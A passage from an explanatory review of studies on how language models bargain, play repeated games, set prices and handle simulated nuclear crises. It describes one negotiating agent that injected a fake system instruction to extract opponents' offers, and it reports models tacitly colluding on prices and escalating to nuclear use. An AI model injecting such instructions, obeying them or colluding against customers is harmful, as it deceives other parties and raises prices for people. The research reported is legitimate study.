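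So the models' behavior changed in the right direction, but by too little. The same was true of how they divided the surplus. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 71%, compared with about 91% in theory, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40% instead of 13%. One behavior changed in the wrong direction. Buyers with high demand should have posed as low-demand buyers most often when they were impatient, because sellers could take more from impatient buyers. They did so in 9% of their turns when they were impatient and 18% when both sides were patient, based on a language model's classification of their messages and reasoning.

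The models took so long partly because they kept haggling over price after demand was clear. Buyers who went first revealed demand immediately by asking for about 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low, but these negotiations took as long as the others. Models might have picked up the habit from written accounts of haggling, but Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information reached agreement with little delay.

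The prompt may be part of the cause. It told both sides that the proposer gets the larger share and that a responder who refuses becomes the proposer. A model could take this as a reason to refuse. In Rubinstein's model that would be a mistake, because the loss from waiting cancels the advantage of proposing next.

Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from low to high cut its average from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and raised the surplus it kept after the cost of delay from 70.7% to 78.5%. So some of the delay occurred because the model hadn't worked through a cost it had been told about. Yet the three most capable models, one from each company, were slower on average than the three weakest, taking 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, although GPT-5.2 was faster than OpenAI's weakest model. The most capable models wrote better contracts, worth 98.9% of the possible surplus compared with 91.0%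 for the weakest, but both groups kept about 65% after the cost of delay.

A delay can benefit one side even when it hurts the pair overall. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, they took an average of 2.46 rounds and GPT-5.2 made $931 before discounting. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, they took 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini made $680. At a discount factor of 0.9, which sellers had in three of the four settings, the extra wait reduces the seller's profit by less than 5%, so GPT-5.2's larger profit outweighed the loss from waiting.

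Bargaining against a copy of itself is a poor test of how well a model claims value, because whatever one copy gains, the other loses. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus as a buyer against itself, but the seller it faced was weak. When selling to GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but took 67% as a buyer from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max.

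Weaker models also failed at the more basic task of refusing deals that lose money. The prompts forbade such deals, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements left one side with a loss. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units when its expected revenue was $2,161, reasoning that this left a small profit. The three most capable models made no such deals when each bargained against itself.

Models don't always follow even a simple rule from theory. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is always at least as good as any other bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. Its errors were harmless here because the item always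 went to the bidder who valued it most.

### Prompts with theory in them

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, covered about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

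All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so apart from chance they differed only in their prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score how much each prompt emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents closed more deals but claimed less in the deals they completed, while dominant agents claimed more. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, describes the same tradeoff in the published study.

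An agent's average gain is its chance of closing a deal multiplied by its average gain from the deals it closes. For example, a hypothetical warm agent that closes a deal in 90% of its negotiations and claims 45% of the surplus in each deal averages about 41% of the surplus, while a dominant agent that closes 60% and claims 60% averages 36%. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents earned more overall and created more value, but the difference in value creation disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals. Warmth helped agents reach deals, but there is no sign that it helped them find better trades.

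These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. But the breakdowns suggest that GPT-4o-mini learned from text how people react to being bullied, and learned to react the same way. When one entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, its opponents often walked away. A bargainer following normative theory would ignore an insult, because it doesn't change what an offer is worth. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with bad treatment.

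The overall winner was an agent called NegoMate. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, its prompt had the model prepare as negotiation textbooks recommend, for example by ranking the issues by importance and deciding in advance when to walk away. Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, went beyond textbook advice on human negotiation by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers. The message assured them that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer.

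NegoMate's success shows that a small model can apply bargaining theory when someone supplies it as a procedure. It leaves open whether GPT-4o-mini would prepare this way unasked, although its training text almost certainly described such preparation. The entrants chose the relevant theory (in Ryle's terms, they picked the right maxim out of thousands), turned it into instructions and tested them in practice negotiations over a used lamp.

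### Real goods and two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which models bargained over people's actual belongings. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the goods, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

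Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed it at $40 and sold it for $35.

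Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either.

This seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where different prompts for the same model had very different results. But the prompts were of different kinds. One Anthropic employee told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which describes an attitude and an opening move. NegoMate's prompt described what to work out before making any offer. Anthropic's sample was also so small that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

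Opus may have done better because it had learned more about bargaining, or only because it estimated the value of a secondhand ruby more accurately. A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu also found that the more capable of two OpenAI models had the advantage, but when Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models in their study, sold to models from other companies, the buyers got most of the surplus.

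The people with worse agents didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Post-training that relies on people's approval could therefore miss much of what separates a good bargainer from a poor one.

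### Where bargainers go wrong

A bargainer who gets a bad price may have misjudged the opponent, or judged correctly and still made the wrong offer. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that distinguishes these two errors. The model negotiates a price with a program whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Because the researchers know everything about the program, they can compute how well a nearly ideal bargainer would do against it.

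Thirteen models played 1,800 negotiations each. Twelve of them closed at least 95% of the possible deals and almost never agreed to an impossible one. Their share of the surplus ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference that counting closed deals would miss. The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini, closed only 52% of possible deals and averaged 19% of the surplus, less than the 27% averaged by a simple program that gave up 1% of its remaining room with each offer. MIT's competition compared prompts for GPT-4o-mini, and models that bargain better on their own may gain less from such advice.

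Zhang and colleagues then gave some of the models help. In one condition, a model received the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, given everything the opponent had done so far. In another, it learned the traits themselves. If U is the average gain in each condition, the gap between the unaided model and the computed ideal is

U(ideal) − U(unaided) = [U(probabilities) − U(unaided)] + [U(traits) − U(probabilities)] + [U(ideal) − U(traits)]

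The first bracket measures the model's loss from misjudging its opponent. The second measures the value of removing the remaining uncertainty, and the third measures the loss that persists even with full information.

Correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Grok 4.20, and they made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. When the researchers revealed the traits, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed the rest of the gap, while GPT-4o-mini still did badly. The two stronger models could use facts about the opponent much better than odds. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $60 can offer slightly more, but a buyer who knows only the odds has to calculate. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be $60 or $90. Offering $90 guarantees a gain of $10, while offering $60 gives an even chance of gaining $40 and, if the seller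 refuses, perhaps another try. Any bargainer would have seen part of the improvement, though, because knowing the traits is worth more than even the best estimate of them.

On TERMS-Bench, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponents but ranked ninth in its share of the surplus. The leading models' beliefs also didn't become more accurate over ten rounds of offers, though each offer was new evidence. Base models' record in forecasting human bargainers suggests that text teaches a lot about how people respond to offers. But TERMS-Bench suggests that this kind of knowledge won't make a model a good bargainer unless it can also use its forecasts to choose what price to offer.

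Friendly messages also cost the models money. All thirteen did worse, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, when the opponent honestly hinted at its stance in its messages than when it revealed little. The wording had no effect on the opponent's prices, so the models could have ignored the messages. Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages led models to concede too much. Models in MIT's competition also responded to tone in addition to terms.

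The opponent in TERMS-Bench follows fixed rules and never learns. A person who bargained with a model repeatedly might notice that it always concedes after a friendly message and exploit that, but this opponent can't. The scores may therefore overstate how well models with predictable habits bargain.

### Telling a model what to calculate

If models have trouble turning beliefs into offers, telling them what to work out may help. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with buyers in AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. Some of the markets have a monopoly seller, allow payment in installments or give the seller a bad reputation. Smaller models made some odd moves. In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and then went back to $480, which showed the seller that it wouldn't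 hold to its lower offers.

The researchers score a buyer with a formula called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the gap between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay. Negotiation power (NP) is how far the price fell from the seller's first demand toward the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

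Suppose a buyer would pay $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400. The seller asks for $550, and they settle on $450. CS is 50/100 = 0.5, and NP is 100/150 = 0.67. If the camera is exactly what the buyer wanted, AR is 1 and the total is about 2.2. The score is based on people's impressions and, questionably, can reward a buyer for talking down an inflated asking price. If the seller had started at $600, NP would have been 150/200 = 0.75, so the buyer would have scored higher for paying the same price.

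Oh and colleagues put MERIT into the buyers' prompts as feedback and compared the results with those from a standard prompt that asks a model to reason before it acts. With the standard prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to feign disinterest and see whether the seller would lower the price. With MERIT, it estimated the seller's cost from the seller's concessions and calculated what it would gain at different prices. The feedback raised the average score of six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.58 to 1.75 when they bargained over a single product. They closed about 96% of deals with either prompt, so the improvement came mainly from better prices.

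The test is partly circular because MERIT was both the advice given to the models and the main measure of their success, so models that received the advice should score higher. Oh and colleagues also report prices and profits, which they describe as consistent with the main results, and another language model usually preferred the negotiations that used MERIT. As with NegoMate, the models bargained better when they were told what to consider, even though the idea of estimating a seller's cost must appear in many of their training texts.

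Because feedback in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, the researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on negotiations that people had preferred. The training examples came from one kind of market, while the tests covered all nine and used a seller model that was not in the examples. With a single product, training barely changed the score, which went from 1.325 to 1.332. With several products to choose from, the score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 65% to 93%. If failed negotiations score zero, as they appear to, the score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. That would mean the model had mostly learned to close deals, which stronger models already did almost every time.

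## How do models play repeated games and compete in markets?

Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about themselves. A seller who will never see the buyer again loses little by breaking a promise, but two shops on the same street set prices every day, and each can respond to the other's price cut the next day. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

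With the usual payoffs (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator), defecting is always better in a single round. Now suppose that the game ends after each round with probability p, and that the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. The game lasts 1/p rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns 3/p. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore better when

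3/p > 5 + (1/p − 1), which means p < 1/2.

If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperating earns an average of 30 points and defecting earns 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3, because there are usually too few later rounds to make up for the points a cooperator gives up now. Game theorists call the prospect of later rounds the shadow of the future.

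The argument also fails if both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players should defect then. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't secure cooperation in round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and played them against each other. A simple program, tit for tat, did better than far more elaborate ones. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, so it punishes a defection in the next round and cooperates again once the opponent does. Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent, because it never defects first. It succeeded by doing fairly well against many opponents, which is winning in Schelling's sense. But it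 isn't always the best choice. Against a program that always cooperates, tit for tat earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 5.

### Do models replay tit for tat?

Textbooks and popular books have retold this story for decades, so a model could cooperate sensibly just by repeating its lesson. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger, in seven tournaments. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions. They received the payoffs, the chance that the game would end and the history of the match, and they gave a reason before each move. After each of the first four phases of a tournament, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost copies.

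In the last tournament, three models played against each other and against a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round, and what two classic strategies would do.

| Player | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the player had defected | Both had defected |
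|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

None of the models played tit for tat. Gemini's play was closest to grim trigger, while Claude cooperated after most betrayals. But these are averages over all opponents and can mislead. It is best to always defect against a random player, so a model that recognized one would cooperate less often in the third column even if it played tit for tat with everyone else.

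The models differed most when the chance of ending was 75%. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% and had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini's choice is the one that the calculation above recommends. (The two models' average scores per move were close, 2.21 and 2.17, but the rules for adding and removing copies magnified small differences.)

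In a sample of Gemini's explanations from this tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros found only one in which it cooperated after considering the chance that the game would end. Gemini had calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. It then recalled that tit for tat had proved highly effective, which is the lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. Cooperating would have been reasonable if its calculation had been right.

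Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because the literature doesn't cover matches between language models and because random endings make the best strategy hard to look up. This is only partly convincing. Unlike the researchers who altered the prisoner's dilemma to expose recall, they kept the textbook payoffs and opponents, and the effect of a shorter game is also a textbook result. The contrast between the models is better evidence. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were presumably trained on much the same literature, yet they did opposite things when the game was short, so the literature alone can't have determined how they played.

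The models were small, and the researchers ran each of the main tournaments only once. In the main tournament with newer models and a 10% chance of ending, a short program did better than either model by estimating which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and choosing the best reply. The program grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o-mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two.

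Larger studies also find that models differ in how they cooperate. Za, Panos and Cuhel analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found marked differences in how readily they forgave and exploited others. The same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers have become more alike in competitive games but not in cooperative ones. This may be because purely competitive games often have a correct solution, whereas the value of cooperating depends on what a player expects of others, and post-training may influence those expectations.

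A Microsoft study covers far more strategies but is harder to rely on. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested unnamed models against 240 known strategies and report that the models matched or beat the best of them, though they gained ground more slowly against strategies that adapted to them. The researchers also compared the models with ten people, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted to a change of strategy more slowly than people did, and in the results that the models adapted faster. Some of the scores are also inconsistent with the game's payoffs. People who cooperated in 78.5% of rounds reportedly averaged 4.12 points, but the highest possible average at that rate of cooperation is 0.785 × 3 + 0.215 × 5 = 3.43.

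### Predicting a partner without adjusting to it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in games of ten rounds. They found a clear case of GPT-4 recognizing an opponent's strategy and still responding badly.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 met a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. This earned it more points, though it looks spiteful, because defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and cooperating earned 8. Both players also knew when the game would end. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

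GPT-4 did poorly at the battle of the sexes. When both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. When they chose differently, neither earned anything. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4's partner did so, starting with GPT-4's favorite, but GPT-4 chose its favorite every time. They therefore matched in only five of the ten rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

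Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was only observing the game. So GPT-4 could predict the pattern but didn't act on it. When prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns in the fifth round.

The same change helped in games against 195 people. In the battle of the sexes, people matched GPT-4's choice more often and earned more when it made a prediction first. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first led to slightly more mutual cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores. Current reasoning models write out steps like these without being asked, so they may not need this prompt.

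### How do models compare with people?

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the models' opponents moved at random, so cooperating never gained them anything in later rounds and was a mistake if the aim was to score points.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in experiments previously run on people. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of another round was 0%, 50% or 75%. People cooperated more as another round became more likely, in 9%, 27% and 38% of their choices. The models averaged 33%, 38% and 38%, so they cooperated far more than people when there would be no second round, and no more at 75% than at 50%.

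Models varied widely around the average. Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. Claude 3.5's choices also depended on how the same one-round game was described. It cooperated every time when told that the game would continue with probability zero, but only 37.5% of the time when told that it would last one round. Apparently the mere mention of continuing was enough to prompt cooperation.

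The researchers had the models play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of two programs with predictable habits. After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would switch to scissors. The first program usually repeats a winning move, so it would play paper again and the model would win. The second program tends to make the same kind of switch as the models, but after a win, so it would change from paper to rock and the model would lose again.

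The results fit this explanation. On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than the first program but 6.4 fewer than the second. People beat the first program by 2.0 rounds and the second by 6.4, because they changed how they played. Reasoning models were no better at this, and DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result of all, winning 20 fewer rounds than the second program.

More recent models do much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it had trouble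 using a long history.

The researchers also had an AI system search for short computer programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had chosen each move. The best one for the two Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each of the opponent's previous moves, and GPT 5.1's included one more piece of history. These programs describe the players' behavior and may not match what happens inside a person or a model. Still, the win rates alone show that the strongest models adapted, because they could learn which program they were playing against only from its moves.

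No player did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed programs, and both people and models did worse against programs that tried to predict them in return. Finding a repeated pattern is also a narrow skill, because in a market a rival may change its behavior in response to what a firm has just done.

### Two sellers on a street

Competition between firms adds another difficulty, because a firm often has to make a lasting decision before it competes on price. In the standard model, published by the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929, two sellers choose locations and then prices, and each customer buys from the seller whose price plus travel cost is lower.

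Imagine a street one kilometer long with 1,000 customers spread evenly along it. Travel costs a customer $10 times the square of the distance in kilometers, and the two cafés on the street have no costs. If they stand at opposite ends and charge p₁ and p₂, the customer who doesn't mind which one to visit is at a distance x from the first café, where

p₁ + 10x² = p₂ + 10(1 − x)², so x = 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/20.

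A café that raises its price earns more per customer but loses customers at the boundary. These effects balance when both cafés charge $10, so each serves 500 people and earns $5,000.

If the first café moved 250 meters toward its rival to gain customers, it would serve about 54% of them, but its profit would fall to about $4,400. Customers could more easily substitute one café for the other, so both would cut their prices, the first to about $8.10 and the second to about $6.90. If both stood on the same spot, each could take every customer by charging slightly less, and the price would fall to zero. So they do best to stay far apart. As with the incumbent and the entrant, we can find this by working backward, in this case from the prices that would follow each choice of location.

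Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, used this model to test whether language models can apply the principles they state. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, answered eight written questions about sellers on a square. Singh worded each question three ways and asked each version three times under five prompts, one plain and four with different added instructions. GPT-5.2 graded the 720 answers, and its scores matched a person's on 176 of a sample of 180.

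Only three of the questions measured the gap between identifying the right principle and applying it. They asked the models to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from what had happened in the market. Each model gave 27 answers to these questions under each set of instructions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 answers (30%) and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 and applied it correctly in 5.

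One set of instructions told the models to state principles, then make predictions, and only then decide. GPT-4.1-mini now applied a principle correctly once. GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 7 answers and applied a principle correctly in 7, and Singh concludes that the instructions fully closed its gap between identifying and applying principles. That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, because correct applications rose by only two and the two rates met partly because the model identified the right principle less often. Singh's table still lists a gap of 15%, which seems to mean that in 4 answers the model identified the principle but didn't apply it, down from 8.

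At least one of the questions also contains an error. In it, two cafés at opposite corners of the square are supposed to be in equilibrium when both charge $25, with travel costing $1 times the squared distance. But if one café cut its price to $24, its share of the 1,000 customers would rise from 50% to 87.5% and its daily profit from $12,500 to $21,000. With those travel costs, the equilibrium price is $1. This wasn't one of the three questions behind the gap, but the error makes the grading of the other answers harder to trust. The experiment suggests that small models often name a principle they can't apply, but it is too small to show how well an instruction fixes the problem.

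### Prices that stay high

Singh's models answered questions about a market. In other experiments, models set prices over hundreds of rounds, often profitably. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market that illustrates the choice they face. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In the single-round equilibrium, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. If all four charged 2.05, as a monopolist owning them all would, each would earn 0.20. But if one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and each rival would earn 0.08.

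This is a prisoner's dilemma in which firms choose prices instead of one of two moves. A firm that cuts its price gains 0.14 in that round. If the others respond by returning to 1.33, it then loses 0.12 in every round of the price war, so two rounds of retaliation are enough to cancel the gain. Firms that understand this can keep prices high without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. Customers pay more as a result.

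Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two models control of competing firms and told them to maximize long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The models couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't tell them how demand depended on price or that the competitor was a computer. The models soon raised prices well above the single-round equilibrium. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

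Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices and profits. One version repeated that the firm should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

The models' written plans suggested concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The model then set substantially higher prices. Inserting reasoning about undercutting the competitor led to lower prices. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer from correlations that the reasons their models gave shaped their moves. The pricing experiment is stronger evidence for that kind of claim because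 the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect.

The models also tended to retaliate against a competitor's low price with low prices of their own, a response that faded over several rounds. This resembles tit for tat, but it is more gradual and suits a market in which firms can choose any price.

### Mixed markets

Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee put inexpensive models from four developers into the four-firm market, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. To measure collusion, Lee compared the firms' average profit, π, with the profits in the single-round equilibrium and under a monopoly:

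collusion = (π − equilibrium profit)/(monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

The measure is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly level. When all four firms used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.79, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.72 and DeepSeek's model 0.24. Firms using GPT-5 nano earned no more than at the equilibrium, because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level and as a result many customers bought nothing. Judged by profits alone, this could be mistaken for competition. Two firms using GPT-5 nano were enough to keep a market from settling down.

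Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Collusion was higher in markets that included Gemini than among the other models on their own, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled at the highest level. Yet Gemini earned less than DeepSeek and Claude when they shared a market, because they charged slightly less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Economists who study price leadership predict this result, since the firm that holds the price up loses sales to the firms that follow it.

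So a model can help every seller in a market without competing well itself. Gemini did this by setting high prices, but a firm trying to beat its rivals would have done better with DeepSeek's model.

Firms can also avoid competition by dividing up products. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and others in which two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 chose how much of two products to make. Each firm gradually withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This left customers with one main seller of each product, but it isn't clear evidence of collusion, because a firm has reason to concentrate on what it makes cheaply even without colluding. Lee also describes a 2026 follow-up with newer models, in which pairs of different models divided markets about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce the problem, but outside enforcement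 did.

### Economics texts or experience?

High prices alone don't show that a model has learned anything from economics texts. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that simpler programs had already reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually raises its estimate of those that have worked well. These programs learned from the market itself, without reading anything about price wars.

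But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, whereas language models can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds, so they must start with something useful. Lee's results support this. All four models had the same instructions and market, yet they ended up with very different prices. Their opening offers already differed before any competitor had acted, so experience in the market can't explain those initial differences.

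The models could be starting from general reasoning. A model whose profit falls after a price cut can infer that competitors may retaliate, just as it can solve an unfamiliar game. The models could also be starting from a maxim in business writing, where warnings about price wars are common. The effect of the prompts fits this second possibility fairly well. A model trained on a lot of business writing has learned both that a firm should consider its long-run profit and that lower prices sell more. Both are true, and a sentence in the prompt may determine which one the model acts on.

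Fish and colleagues say that nobody knows which part of training makes the models avoid price wars, since researchers can't yet trace behavior like this precisely to particular documents. An easier experiment would present the same market as an abstract game in which players choose numbers and receive points, with no mention of firms, prices or customers. If the models still settled on high numbers as quickly, they wouldn't need business maxims to collude. If they competed instead, the business setting was probably triggering those maxims.

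## How do models handle deterrence and escalation?

Leaders in a nuclear crisis may not get a chance to correct a mistake, and no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war that others could learn from. Strategists therefore developed theories of such crises in advance, and language models have been trained on much of what they wrote.

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic gestures to all-out nuclear war. Some rungs have a firebreak between them, a boundary that both sides hesitate to cross, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. A side has escalation dominance when it can credibly threaten to climb to the next rung and its opponent would rather back down than follow. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking and didn't expect every crisis to follow it.

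In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied how leaders misread each other. A state that feels threatened may arm only to defend itself. Its rival mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In such a spiral, a threat that would have stopped an aggressor makes a frightened opponent more dangerous.

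The two theories can therefore lead to opposite moves. If a neighbor brings missiles up to the border, a state following Kahn's logic would match the move and prepare to exceed it, while a state following Jervis's would first try to find out whether the neighbor is afraid.

Researchers began putting models into simulated crises in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

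### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads. State Beta had 347 warheads but a far larger army.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how credible its rival was. It then forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Each option had a numerical value that the models couldn't see. The table shows some of the options.

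| Hidden value | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 20 | Economic Pressure | Limited sanctions |
| 60 | Escalated Border Actions | Artillery exchanges and limited air strikes |
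| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Full-scale assault |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Targeting the rival's forces and demanding withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparing a strategic strike, with a last chance to yield |
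| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

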